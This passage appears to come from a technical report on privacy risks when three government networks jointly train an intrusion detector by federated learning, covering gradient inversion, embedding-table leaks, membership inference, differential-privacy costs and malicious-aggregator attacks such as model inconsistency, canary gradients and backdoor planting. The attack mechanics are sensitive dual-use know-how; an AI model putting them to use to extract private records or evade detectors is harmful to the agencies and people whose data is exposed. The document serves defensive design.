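On four datasets, Vero and colleagues recovered 70.8% to 84.9% of the data from batches of 32 records. Even with batches of 128, they could pick out a quarter of the data and recover well over 90% of it correctly.

Chen and colleagues explain that recovered traffic is useful to an attacker because it contains network addresses, ports, packet sizes and the timing of connections. An intruder who knows what a network's ordinary traffic looks like can shape an attack to resemble it. In their experiments, traffic built from reconstructed records evaded Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector. Their proposed defence computes the update from altered records that produce nearly the same gradient, and it reduced accuracy by up to 3%.

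These attacks mostly target one participant's update. But if every domain takes a single training step from the same model, the sum of their gradients has the same form as the gradient of one larger batch. *ARES* (2026) notes that this makes reconstruction significantly harder, because the attacker has to recover all the records together. Three domains with batches of 32 still produce a combined batch of only 96, which is smaller than the largest that Vero and colleagues attacked with some success. Elkordy and colleagues ran a matching attack on sums of updates from handwritten digits, and the reconstructions got worse as more participants joined. Mixing therefore does protect the records, but how much depends on the number of participants, and three is close to the minimum.

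### Names in the embedding table

Detectors that read logs have a more specific weakness, because much of a log consists of names. A neural network can't multiply a user name by a weight, so it looks the name up in an embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each term. In Emanuello and Golczynski's detector, each row has eight numbers, so a table of 10,667 terms would contain about 85,000 of the model's 185,189 weights.

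A row gets a gradient only if its term occurred in the training data. The table below shows one number from each of three rows.

| Term | Civilian agency | Unclassified military | Classified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common Windows program | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| A user name found only on the classified network | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A file name that occurred nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the common program, the sum combines changes from all three networks, which obscures each network's change. Only the classified network's update changes the values for the user name, so the sum contains that exact change and reveals that the name occurred. Elkordy and colleagues' guarantee fails in this situation, which ordinary log data produces.

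The weakness has been known since 2019, when Melis and colleagues used the non-zero rows of embedding tables to infer what was in a participant's data. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz write in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) that the attack needs individual updates, so encrypted aggregation defeats it. That is reasonable for a large federation, where a non-zero row in the sum shows only that some participant used the term. But in a federation of three, the civilian agency can rule itself out, and the term may reveal which of the other two networks it came from.

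Even if the domains agreed on a public list of programs and tools instead of building a vocabulary from their logs, the sum would still show when each program or tool came into use. If a row that had never changed began to change, every participant would learn that a particular administration or hacking tool had appeared on another network.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes releasing a position in the sum only if enough participants contributed a non-zero value there. With a minimum of two, the aggregator would never see the 3 in the table. But the protocol reveals to the aggregator which positions each participant has changed, and in an embedding table those positions show which terms the participant has seen, which is the information that needs protecting. The shared model would also learn nothing about terms that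 only one domain has seen, and these might include a new piece of malware.

A simpler precaution is to leave names out of the shared model. Each domain could replace user names with roles, such as "administrator", and file paths with general types. This would make detection somewhat weaker, because an anomaly detector could no longer learn that a particular account never runs a particular program. A domain could still train a second, local detector on the full names.

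Adding threat intelligence to training can create a similar leak. In the campaign detector by Röder and colleagues, part of each update depends on which traffic matched known indicators of attack. They acknowledge that gradient inversion could expose the source addresses that matched, and that an observer learns more with every round. Since their method doesn't work with encrypted aggregation, they suggest adding noise instead.

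### What long local training blurs

The division that recovered port 443 requires a gradient from a single training step, but federated averaging uses many local steps. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the observer sees the weights at the start and the end, and the difference between them is a sum of gradients computed at many intermediate points. An attack that treats this sum as one gradient at the starting point becomes less accurate with each additional local step.

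Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, measured how the number of training steps affects the reconstruction of batches of four small photographs. On their score for visual difference, anything above 0.1 means the reconstruction is unrecognisable. One attack's reconstructions scored 0.02 after a single step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. When the participant used a different small batch for each step, reconstruction failed within ten steps, even if the attacker knew the batch size. A server in Emanuello and Golczynski's experiment would take nearly 47,000 steps to go through its records once.

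The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects what an update reveals. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each weight's change according to the recent size of its gradients, so its first step changes every weight by about the same amount. The gradients of 8.86 and 0.02 might both become changes of 0.001, and dividing one change by the other would give 1 instead of 443. Later steps preserve more of the differences in size, but by then the changes mix many records.

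Attackers can undo some of the blurring. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, estimate the missing intermediate gradients from two points near the path between the starting and final weights. This improved the quality of reconstructed images by 4.65 decibels over an earlier method, a clear gain. But the attack assumes that the observer knows the labels of the training images and sees one participant's update, and that the participant uses plain gradient steps without momentum. Xia and colleagues exclude cases where encrypted aggregation hides individual updates.

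Long local training doesn't protect the embedding table in the same way. If a term never occurs, its row gets no gradient at any step, and Adam leaves the row unchanged if its state is reset at the start of each round. Some training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step, but the unused rows all shrink by the same proportion, so they are easy to recognise. A longer round therefore makes it harder to tell when a term occurred, but anyone who can see the update can still tell whether it occurred.

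Elkordy and colleagues found that the sum leaked more information about a participant per round when participants made more passes through their local data, though the increase was less than proportional. They suggest that this happens because the update becomes more specific to the participant's own data. However, longer local training also reduces the number of rounds the model needs. To reach 85% accuracy on handwritten digits, federated averaging leaked about half as much in total as sending one gradient per round. Long rounds still look like the better choice for separate domains, where fewer crossings are preferable anyway.

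### Why researchers disagree about the danger

Du and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The attacks they tested worked mainly on small images in batches of fewer than 30, and only early in training. Reconstructed photographs of clocks showed the outline but not the time. Simple processing that participants may do anyway, such as sending weights at lower precision, often stopped an attack.

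Other groups reached similar conclusions. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks depended on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, consider trial-and-error matching the most practical attack because it needs no special access, but find that it performs poorly, partly because a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different records. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls passive image reconstruction "improbable" for modern models, even when an update is computed from a single image.

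*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested inversion on aggregated gradients alone, in a system that trains language models to answer questions. The sum still contained usable information about the participants' data, and the paper warns that this is a particular problem for federations of a few institutions. The aggregator recovered the general character of the data rather than exact records, but that was enough to prepare a later attack on the model.

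The studies disagree partly because they test different data. Most of the sceptical ones use images, and even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. One of Emanuello and Golczynski's log records has only 27 fields, each with a limited set of possible terms, so an attacker has far less to work out. Vero and colleagues' results on tabular data are much worse for the defender than most results on photographs.

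Reconstruction errors also affect the harm differently for images and network records. A reconstructed photograph with small errors throughout may still be recognisable, while a network address with one wrong digit belongs to another computer. But a reconstruction that gets 26 fields wrong and one user name right could do real damage on a classified network. Average scores for reconstruction quality don't capture either case well.

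Du and colleagues also prove that if a batch contains more values than the model has weights, at least one other batch would produce exactly the same gradient. At 27 values per log record, the 185,189-weight detector reaches this limit at about 6,900 records. A whole round on 24 million records is far above the limit, so nobody could recover all of them from one update, but the theorem does not protect a single batch of 512 records, which is far below it.

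The sceptics are therefore probably right about a federation that trains for thousands of steps between exchanges and encrypts the aggregation. Their findings are much less reassuring for one that exchanges gradients after every batch, as Emanuello and Golczynski's servers did. Neither conclusion covers leaks through the embedding table or through colluding domains subtracting their own updates from the total, since these leaks don't depend on reconstructing whole records.

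### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Models usually make smaller errors on their training records than on similar records outside the training data. If a detector gives an unusually low anomaly score to an odd combination of user, program and file, that combination may have been in its training data.

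Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that participants in a federation can more easily infer whether a record was used in training than ordinary users of a finished model can, because participants see every intermediate version. They can follow how the error on one record changes from round to round. According to *United We Defend* (2026), attacks that track a model over time in this way work better than attacks on the updates themselves. Encrypted aggregation doesn't hinder this tracking, because every participant receives the shared model after each round.

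This could matter to an intruder with access to one domain, who knows exactly what traffic their own malware produces. If the shared detector appears to have trained on that traffic, the intruder can infer that some agency has captured it, and perhaps labelled it, and can change methods. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the related point that knowing which records a model trained on helps an attacker plan evasion. It describes an entry in a NIST red-team challenge on genetic data. The entry ranked first against the federated models trained with little or no noise.

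Kerkouche and colleagues go a step further and identify which participant holds a record, using only sums. Their method exploits changes in who takes part. Suppose that the three domains' changes stay at 4, 7 and 1, and that two domains take part in each of three rounds:

| Participants in the round | Sum |
|---|---|
| Civilian and unclassified military | 11 |
| Civilian and classified | 5 |
| Unclassified military and classified | 8 |

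The sums add up to 24, which counts every domain twice, so the three changes total 12. Subtracting each pair's sum from 12 gives the missing domain's change, and even an outside aggregator can do this. Real updates vary from round to round, so Kerkouche and colleagues combine the equations from many rounds. They first reduce each sum to a few numbers that indicate whether the record was present, then work out each participant's share of those numbers. This gives more accurate results than trying to recover whole updates.

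The method suits a system that picks a random group of phones for each round. If the same three domains take part in every round, the aggregator keeps getting the same equation and can't separate their updates. Each absence gives it a different equation, which can help it do so. This is another reason to cancel a round when a domain is missing, or at least to keep absences rare.

Attackers can also try to infer general properties of a participant's data, such as whether a government network uses a certain security product or whether its activity has suddenly increased at night. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists an attack that infers such properties from the shared model despite encrypted aggregation. It also lists attacks that identify which participant supplied a record, or determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. For a classified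 network, learning that a named person has an account there could be as damaging as recovering a log record.

Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from images and other standard test data, so it is hard to say how well they would work on logs. Logs contain huge numbers of near-identical records, so a model's error on a routine event is weak evidence of whether one particular copy was in the training data. Rare records are easier to recognise, and on a classified network they are likely to include the sensitive ones.

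Membership inference also works on the finished model, so anyone with a copy, even a stolen one, can try it long after training ends. Stronger encryption during training would not make this any harder. Adding noise to the updates can limit what the model reveals, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

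## What added noise can hide, and its cost in accuracy

Adding random noise can limit what people infer from the sum of the updates or from the finished model, which encrypted aggregation doesn't do. *FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) describes the two protections as complementary. Its system, which trains a model of gene activity across a few institutions, uses only encrypted aggregation. The paper leaves noise for later work because it would make the model less useful.

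With three government networks, noise can hide a single log entry with a moderate loss of accuracy. Hiding everything about one network takes so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing.

### The two parameters of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, obtained by adding noise, on how much one protected unit of data can change the output. The unit might be a log record, a user account or a domain's whole dataset. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ only in one unit. A training procedure $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

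$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the unit can change the probability of any result, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so a result that has a 10% chance without a certain record has at most a 27% chance with it, plus $\delta$.

The parameter $\delta$ (delta) allows for rare failures. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, point out that if $\delta$ is greater than one divided by the number of records, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. With a million records, a $\delta$ of 0.00001 is ten times that threshold, so the definition alone doesn't rule this out. The usual kind of noise doesn't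 fail this way, and Near and Darais consider 0.00001 reasonable for it.

### Clipping an update and adding noise

Noise can hide a contribution only if the contribution's size is limited. Participants therefore agree on a maximum length for each update, called the clipping bound, and scale down any update that exceeds it. For example, an update that changes two weights by 6 and 8 has length 10, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the bound is 5, the participant halves the changes to 3 and 4. Lowering the bound reduces the noise needed but distorts the updates more.

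The Gaussian mechanism then adds a random number from a bell curve to every coordinate. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, give a formula that converts the noise into $\varepsilon$. For a clipping bound $C$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it is approximately

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C}{\sigma}\right)^2 + \frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

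With $\delta$ at 0.00001, the square root is about 4.8. If the noise is also 4.8 times the bound, the two terms are 0.02 and 1.00, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 1.02. A tighter version of the formula gives about 0.83, so the simple one overestimates $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee still holds after any later processing of the noisy result. It therefore covers the finished model and any stolen copies, which encryption during training does not protect.

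### Sharing the noise among the participants

If the aggregator adds the noise, the domains have to trust it with the exact sum. Kairouz and colleagues have each participant add a share of the noise before encrypting its update, so the aggregator sees only the noisy sum. The variances of independent noise (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so three shares with a standard deviation of 2.8 times the bound combine to a standard deviation of 4.8 times the bound.

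Suppose that the model has only one weight, which the three domains want to change by 4, 7 and 1, and that the clipping bound is 7. The total noise needs a standard deviation of 33.6, and each share one of 19.4. One round might look like this:

| Domain | Change | Noise | Value before encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Unclassified military network | 7 | −8 | −1 |
| Classified military network | 1 | 14 | 15 |
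| Sum | 12 | 27 | 39 |

The aggregator learns 39 instead of 12. The modulus for the masks has to be large enough for the noise as well as the updates.

Colluding participants can subtract their own noisy values from the sum. If the civilian agency and the unclassified military network subtract their 25 and −1 from 39, they get 15, and only the classified network's noise still hides its true value of 1. The guarantee by Kairouz and colleagues therefore relies only on the noise from trustworthy participants. With just one trustworthy participant in this example, $\varepsilon$ rises from 1.02 to 1.80. Even without collusion, a participant that studies the sum can subtract its own noise, which raises $\varepsilon$ to 1.26. If a domain drops out, its noise is missing too.

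To keep $\varepsilon$ near 1 when the other two collude, each domain has to add noise of 4.8 times the bound by itself. The noise in the sum is then 8.3 times the bound. Sharing the noise among three domains therefore reduces the total by a factor of at most 1.7, compared with 1,000 for a million phones.

Some earlier designs had all participants generate the same noise from a secret seed. Kairouz and colleagues object that a single curious participant could then subtract all of it.

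Encrypted aggregation requires whole numbers, so Kairouz and colleagues round the updates at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with 30% probability and 42 otherwise. They then add noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The sum of several such noise values doesn't exactly follow a discrete Gaussian, but they prove the difference is negligible at practical settings. In their experiments, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match the accuracy of a trusted server adding ordinary Gaussian noise.

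### One domain among three, or one record among a million

To hide a whole domain, each domain clips its entire update to the bound $C$. The sum of three updates then has a length of at most $3C$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $4.8C$ in every coordinate. The noise in a single coordinate is typically larger than the whole sum. Across the 185,189 weights of Emanuello and Golczynski's detector, the noise has a total length of about $2{,}070C$, nearly 700 times the longest possible sum.

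In a federation of 6,000 phones, the same noise would be added to a sum of up to $6{,}000C$, so hiding a whole participant can work for a phone company even though it fails for three government networks.

The calculation also understates the noise the three networks would need. Kairouz and colleagues define their guarantee for adding or removing a participant, but everyone in a small federation knows who takes part, so the noise has to hide what each domain's data contains. Replacing one dataset with another can change the sum by up to $2C$, which requires twice as much noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

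To hide one record, each domain clips every record's gradient to a length of at most $C$ and adds up the clipped gradients. With a million records across the three domains, the total can be as long as $1{,}000{,}000C$, and the same noise of $2{,}070C$ is only 0.2% of that maximum. Gradients from real records point in different directions, so the total is usually much shorter. If it were 1% of the maximum, the noise would be about 21% of the total, which is noticeable but may be tolerable.

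This comparison assumes that each domain computes a single gradient from all its records. In federated averaging, a record can influence many local steps, so a domain has to clip gradients and add noise at each step. Training on random batches reduces the noise required, because each record is absent from most batches.

### The cost of repeated rounds

Every round reveals a little more about the same data. The simplest rule, as Near and Darais explain, is to add up the values of $\varepsilon$, so ten analyses at 0.1 have a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. With Gaussian noise, more careful accounting shows that the total grows more slowly, because the ratio $C/\sigma$ in the formula is multiplied by only $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

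| Rounds | Total ε with noise of 4.8 times the bound | Noise needed in each round to keep ε at 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 4.8 times the bound |
| 8 | 3.0 | 13.6 times |
| 100 | 12.2 | 48 times |
| 47,000 | about 1,230 | about 1,040 times |

The last row corresponds to one pass through the data in Emanuello and Golczynski's experiment. It applies to hiding a whole domain, since the domain contributes to every exchange of gradients. A record in only one batch contributes only once per pass.

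*Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) reports similar growth in an experiment with three participants. On banking data, $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.109 after the first round to 0.357 after the tenth, a factor of 3.3, which is close to the square root of ten.

More training can't make up for the noise needed to protect a whole domain. Over $T$ rounds, the three domains' updates can add up to at most $3T$ times the bound. If each round has enough noise to keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 1.02, the noise adds up to $4.8T$ times the bound in every coordinate, so the ratio of the largest possible total update to the noise stays the same.

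When a model is retrained regularly, new log records start with no privacy loss, and old ones stop accumulating it once training no longer uses them. But a domain's privacy loss keeps growing for as long as the domain takes part, because it contributes to every retraining.

### A fact repeated in thousands of records

Record-level protection hides any single log entry, but government agencies often need to hide facts that appear in thousands of entries, such as which security sensor a network uses. Removing one entry leaves that fact visible in the others.

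Protection weakens as more records share a fact. Under the group-privacy rule, $k$ such records can move the sum by up to $k$ times the clipping bound, so $kC$ replaces $C$ in the formula. The table assumes one round with noise of 4.8 times the clipping bound. Its last column shows how certain of the fact an observer could become after starting from even odds, ignoring the small allowance for $\delta$.

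| Records that share the fact | ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.09 | 89% |
| 5 | 5.54 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 99.9995% |

These are upper limits, so an actual attacker may learn much less. But the guarantee is practically worthless by ten records. If the same sensor appears in 5,000 entries, those entries could move the sum by up to 5,000 times the bound, while the noise in each coordinate is 4.8 times the bound.

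Such a fact may be easy to find in the embedding table, where each term has its own row. If each of the 5,000 entries puts only 1% of its allowed change into one number in the sensor's row, always in the same direction, the total is 50 times the change allowed for one entry and about ten times the noise.

Near and Darais give a similar example with website logs. Protecting each event hides a single visit to a web address but not repeated visits. They recommend protecting all of a person's data by default. They consider the choice of unit in many ways more important than $\varepsilon$.

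A government federation could choose to protect a unit between a record and a domain, such as all the records from one computer. If each computer's combined gradient is limited to $C$, the sum across 10,000 computers is at most $10{,}000C$. The noise of $2{,}070C$ would be about 21% of that maximum, and a larger share of the actual sum if the gradients partly cancel out. This noise could hide what happened on one computer, but it wouldn't hide a sensor that runs on all of them.

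Near and Darais also discuss limiting the number of records from each computer. The noise then has to grow with the limit. A limit of ten would discard nearly all of the three million records that a computer in Emanuello and Golczynski's data produced in a day. Limits that reset every day are weaker because they don't protect activity that recurs from day to day.

Noise is therefore a poor way to hide which software a classified network runs. Leaving product names out of the shared model, as with user names, protects them much more directly.

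### Accuracy lost in intrusion detection

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, measured how much record-level noise lowers a detection model's F1 score. They divided UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, among ten simulated participants with the same mix of attacks. The score was 0.954 without noise, 0.85 with $\varepsilon$ at 3 and 0.738 with $\varepsilon$ at 1.

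The noise reduced detection of rare attacks the most. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, the detector found 52.5% of shellcode attacks, which inject small malicious programs, and 20% of worms, though the test included only five. Without noise, the detection rate for the worst-detected type of attack was 75% of the rate for the best-detected type, but with $\varepsilon$ at 1 it was about 20%.

This loss occurs because noise that hides whether a few records were used also makes those records hard to learn from. Five labelled records of a new attack can move the sum by at most five times the clipping bound, which is about as much as the noise in a single coordinate. This weakens the main argument for training together, which is that one network can learn about an attack that another has labelled. The model can learn more easily if the other network has thousands of labelled examples, but then record-level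 noise doesn't hide that the other network saw the attack.

Poor training settings can make noise look more harmful than it is. Tory and colleagues initially used the same learning rate at every noise level, and the F1 score at $\varepsilon = 1$ was only 0.007. Lowering the learning rate as the noise increased raised the score to 0.738.

Their results may nevertheless understate the loss of accuracy. They report noise of 0.189 for an $\varepsilon$ of 1. If this is a multiple of the clipping bound, as is usual, a single training step at a $\delta$ of 0.00001 would give an $\varepsilon$ of up to 39 under the simple formula. Sampling batches at random lowers that figure, but probably not to 1. Unless the paper scales its noise differently, actually achieving an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would reduce accuracy more than they report.

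The problem is much clearer in *FedSecureFormer* (2025), a detector for attacks on connected vehicles. It reports a performance loss of 4.04% at $\varepsilon = 6.329$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, but its noise setting was 0.001. By the same reading, one step would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 500,000. Performance dropped significantly when the noise setting exceeded 0.5, so the small loss seems to come from adding almost no noise.

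*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* tested noise on genetic data with only four participants. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 largely stopped membership inference, but the model failed to learn, with accuracy between 16% and 47%. An $\varepsilon$ of 200 reduced the attack's accuracy by about 28%, to 38.4%, so a good deal of leakage remained. Noise may reduce accuracy less on networks with millions of log records, because the noise needed to protect each record is smaller relative to a larger sum.

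Malpetti and colleagues tested attacks on their model without adding noise. Mixing public data into each institution's training set brought membership inference close to random guessing. Government agencies could try the same with public traffic data. But mixing in public data doesn't guarantee protection against untested attacks, and the result depends on the mathematics of their gene model, which isn't a neural network.

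### Domains with different privacy requirements

A classified network may require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 while a civilian agency accepts 3. The usual methods apply the strictest requirement to everyone, which adds noise that the civilian agency doesn't need.

*Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) proposes an alternative called GDPFed, developed partly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. GDPFed groups participants by their privacy requirements and adds noise separately in each group. An extended version, GDPFed+, also discards the smallest values in each group's noisy sum and adjusts how often each group takes part.

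The table shows accuracy on photographs of house numbers, with 6,000 participants and 100 rounds of training, and average accuracy over four image and text datasets. The privacy guarantee covers each participant's whole dataset. For the house numbers, the three groups had $\varepsilon$ values of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with $\delta$ at about 0.00007.

| Method | House numbers | Average of four datasets |
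|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 70.0% |
| Strictest requirement for everyone | 40.8% | 44.9% |
| GDPFed | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| GDPFed+ | 71.1% | 56.9% |

The improvement is large, but much of it depends on having many participants. Only about 5% of them took part in each round of the house-number test, which by Xu and colleagues' formula requires a twentieth of the noise needed if everyone took part. Three domains can't gain much by leaving participants out, and if one sits out a round, the other two can work out each other's updates, apart from any noise.

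Grouping causes another problem in a small federation. GDPFed uses encrypted aggregation within each group and gives the server each group's sum. If all three domains have different requirements, each forms a group of one, so the server receives each domain's own noisy update and encrypted aggregation adds no protection. ORNL describes the method as suitable for collaborations with just a few partners, but Xu and colleagues tested it with 600 to 6,000 participants.

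The guarantee for the whole system also assumes that no record appears in two groups. A connection between a civilian and a military computer may leave an entry in both networks' logs. Xu and colleagues show that the two groups' values of $\varepsilon$ add up for such a record, so requirements of 0.5 and 3 give a combined value of 3.5.

Oak Ridge researchers have also developed TraMark, which helps trace a stolen model. The server puts a different hidden watermark in each participant's copy, so the owner of a leaked model can identify whose copy it was. The watermark doesn't hide anything about the training data. TraMark also requires the server to read the model and send out different versions, which conflicts with designs that hide the model from the server or check that every participant received the same model.

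### Judging a claimed guarantee

NIST published the final version of its guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues, in March 2025. NIST says the revisions made the draft's language more precise, and that the guidelines should help organisations assess vendors' promises, such as a claim that nobody can be re-identified.

According to the draft, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less provides strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, but experiments have shown that values at the higher end don't always protect people in practice. The value of $\varepsilon$ also depends on $\delta$. In one of the draft's examples, the same guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of 1.45 if $\delta$ is 0.01, and 4.39 if $\delta$ is $10^{-20}$. Two values of $\varepsilon$ are comparable only if they have the same $\delta$ and protected unit.

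Privacy claims often emphasise $\varepsilon$ alone. *Federated Learning Architecture* reports "high-level privacy with a very small epsilon value" of 0.3374 for one test. For a bank, the meaning of that value would depend greatly on whether it covers one record, one customer or all the bank's data. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) also says that this unit matters, as does who applies the noise.

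Some privacy specialists want organisations to publish these details. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, excludes projects from its main list if they don't publish their parameters and protected unit. *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a NIST draft by Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025), proposes a public register of deployments.

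A federation of security domains should ask for the total number of rounds, including later retraining, and how many participants' noise has to remain secret, as well as $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the protected unit. The guarantee depends on all of these. Protection calculated for three honest domains and one round could be much weaker with two honest domains and monthly retraining.

Near and Darais warn that added noise doesn't reduce the risk from exact figures released separately from the same data. If the domains publish their exact record counts to weight the average, or build a common vocabulary from their logs, the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover the counts or the vocabulary.

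## Attacks by an aggregator that tampers with the model

The security proofs for encrypted aggregation cover how the updates are added together, but not how participants compute them from the model the aggregator sends. An aggregator that alters this model can make the sum reveal far more than it normally would. It can also plant a backdoor in the model it returns, so that the shared detector misses attacks the aggregator chooses.

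Three government networks can check with little effort that they all received the same model, which stops the most direct of these attacks. To stop the others, they need to verify the aggregator's sum and compute the new model from it themselves.

### Different models for different domains

The most direct attack is what Pasquini and colleagues call model inconsistency. The aggregator sends the real model to one participant, the target, and an altered model to everyone else. The altered model produces an update of zero whatever data it is trained on, so the sum equals the target's update.

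The altered model relies on ReLU. A unit with weights of zero and a bias of −1 always computes −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A tiny change to the weights or the bias would still give 0, so the gradient is zero and training does not change them. In a simple network, disabling the first layer this way and keeping all biases at or below zero stops all learning except in the last layer's bias, which the aggregator can ignore. Pasquini and colleagues also extend the method to networks without ReLU.

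If the classified network is the target, the other two domains compute changes of 0 instead of 4 and 7. With the same masks as before, the domains send these numbers:

| Domain | Model received | Change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | Altered | 0 | + 30 + 55 | 85 |
| Unclassified military network | Altered | 0 | − 30 + 20 | −10, which becomes 90 |
| Classified military network | Real | 1 | − 55 − 20 | −74, which becomes 26 |

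The aggregator adds the masked values to get 201 and keeps the last two digits, 01, which is the classified network's exact change. The masks worked as designed, since the aggregator learned only the sum. Homomorphic encryption doesn't prevent the attack either if the aggregator receives the decrypted sum. If the participants decrypt the sum among themselves, the aggregator sees the target's update only if it is a participant or colludes with one.

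The attack works just as well with a million participants, so a larger federation is no safer against it. It also works with federated averaging, because a domain that receives the altered model computes a gradient of zero at every local step and returns the model unchanged. The aggregator can target a different domain each time and run honest rounds in between.

Once the aggregator has a single domain's update, it can try to use the passive methods to reconstruct records, or it can look for changed rows in the embedding table.

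Noise gives only partial protection. An aggregator responsible for adding the noise can leave it out. If the participants add it themselves, enough noise can still hide a record, but anything the aggregator does learn must come from the targeted participant.

The other domains would easily notice an update made up entirely of zeros. If they then refused to send it, too few participants would remain for the protocol to produce a sum. The target can't detect the attack on its own, because its model is genuine. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less obvious version, in which the target gets an untrained model and the others get a well-trained one. The well-trained model produces only small changes, so the target's large changes dominate the sum.

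### Testing one domain for one record

The canary-gradient attack, also by Pasquini and colleagues, is harder to detect because it alters very little of the model. The aggregator trains the target's copy so that one unit becomes active only if a particular record is in the batch, and disables the same unit in everyone else's copy. If the summed update contains any change to that unit's weights, the target probably has the record.

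In tests on three sets of small images, the attack used a canary of two weights, about 0.0007% of the model. It never missed the record, and its overall accuracy was about 99% with batches of up to 128. Similar images caused some false alarms, which became more common in larger batches. Honest updates also contain many zeros, so looking for zeros doesn't reliably expose the attack.

To train the canary, the aggregator needs examples of the same general kind of data, which an agency with its own logs would have. The aggregator can also search for a property, such as any sign of a certain security product or piece of malware, instead of one record. A canary identifies which domain held a record, while membership inference on the shared model leaves some doubt. Nobody seems to have tried this attack on logs, where large numbers of near-identical records could cause more false alarms.

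### One altered model for everyone

An aggregator can instead send every domain the same altered model, so the domains cannot detect the tampering by comparing their copies. The alterations separate records that an ordinary gradient would mix together.

Suppose that a batch contains three connections, to ports 22, 80 and 443. The aggregator sets up one unit that is active only for ports above 50 and another that is active only for ports above 100. If the error signals are 0.03 for port 80 and 0.02 for port 443, the gradients are:

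| Unit | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Active above 50 | 0.03 × 80 + 0.02 × 443 = 11.26 | 0.05 |
| Active above 100 | 0.02 × 443 = 8.86 | 0.02 |
| Difference | 2.40 | 0.03 |

Dividing 2.40 by 0.03 gives 80. With complete records, each unit responds to a weighted combination of all the fields, and the same subtraction and division recover every field.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an attack that lets the aggregator confirm its reconstructions are correct. The aggregator uses many units to divide the range of possible values into slices. In the next round, it divides the occupied slices further and changes the weights in later layers. If two records still share a slice, the new weights mix them in different proportions, so the earlier signal no longer fits the new signals. If it does fit, each record is alone in its slice and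 the reconstruction is correct.

On census data, the attack recovered all 2,048 records in a batch within 11 rounds and confirmed in the twelfth that they were correct. Vero and colleagues' passive attack on tabular data could only estimate which values were correct.

That test used a single training step per round. Diana and colleagues also tried federated averaging, with 1,024 census records and 30 rounds of attack. The table shows how many records they recovered on average:

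| Passes through the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 803 | 804 |
| 2 | 419 | 647 | 863 |
| 3 | 324 | 521 | 761 |
| 5 | 259 | 403 | 547 |

More local steps generally made the attack weaker, because training moves the model away from the aggregator's settings, but the attack still recovered about a quarter of the records when each round had 40 steps (five passes of eight batches). A single pass through one server's data in Emanuello and Golczynski's experiment takes more than a thousand times as many steps, and the attack would probably fail there. But the aggregator may also choose the training settings, as it does in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, so the domains should agree on a minimum number of local steps in advance.

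The attack also needs a fully connected first layer and known limits on each field's values. Diana and colleagues' network had 1,000 units in that layer, and a detector with fewer would probably take more rounds to attack. They attacked a single participant's update. If every domain takes one step from the same altered model, however, the sum of their updates should behave like the gradient of one larger batch, so encrypted aggregation would hide only which domain a recovered record came from.

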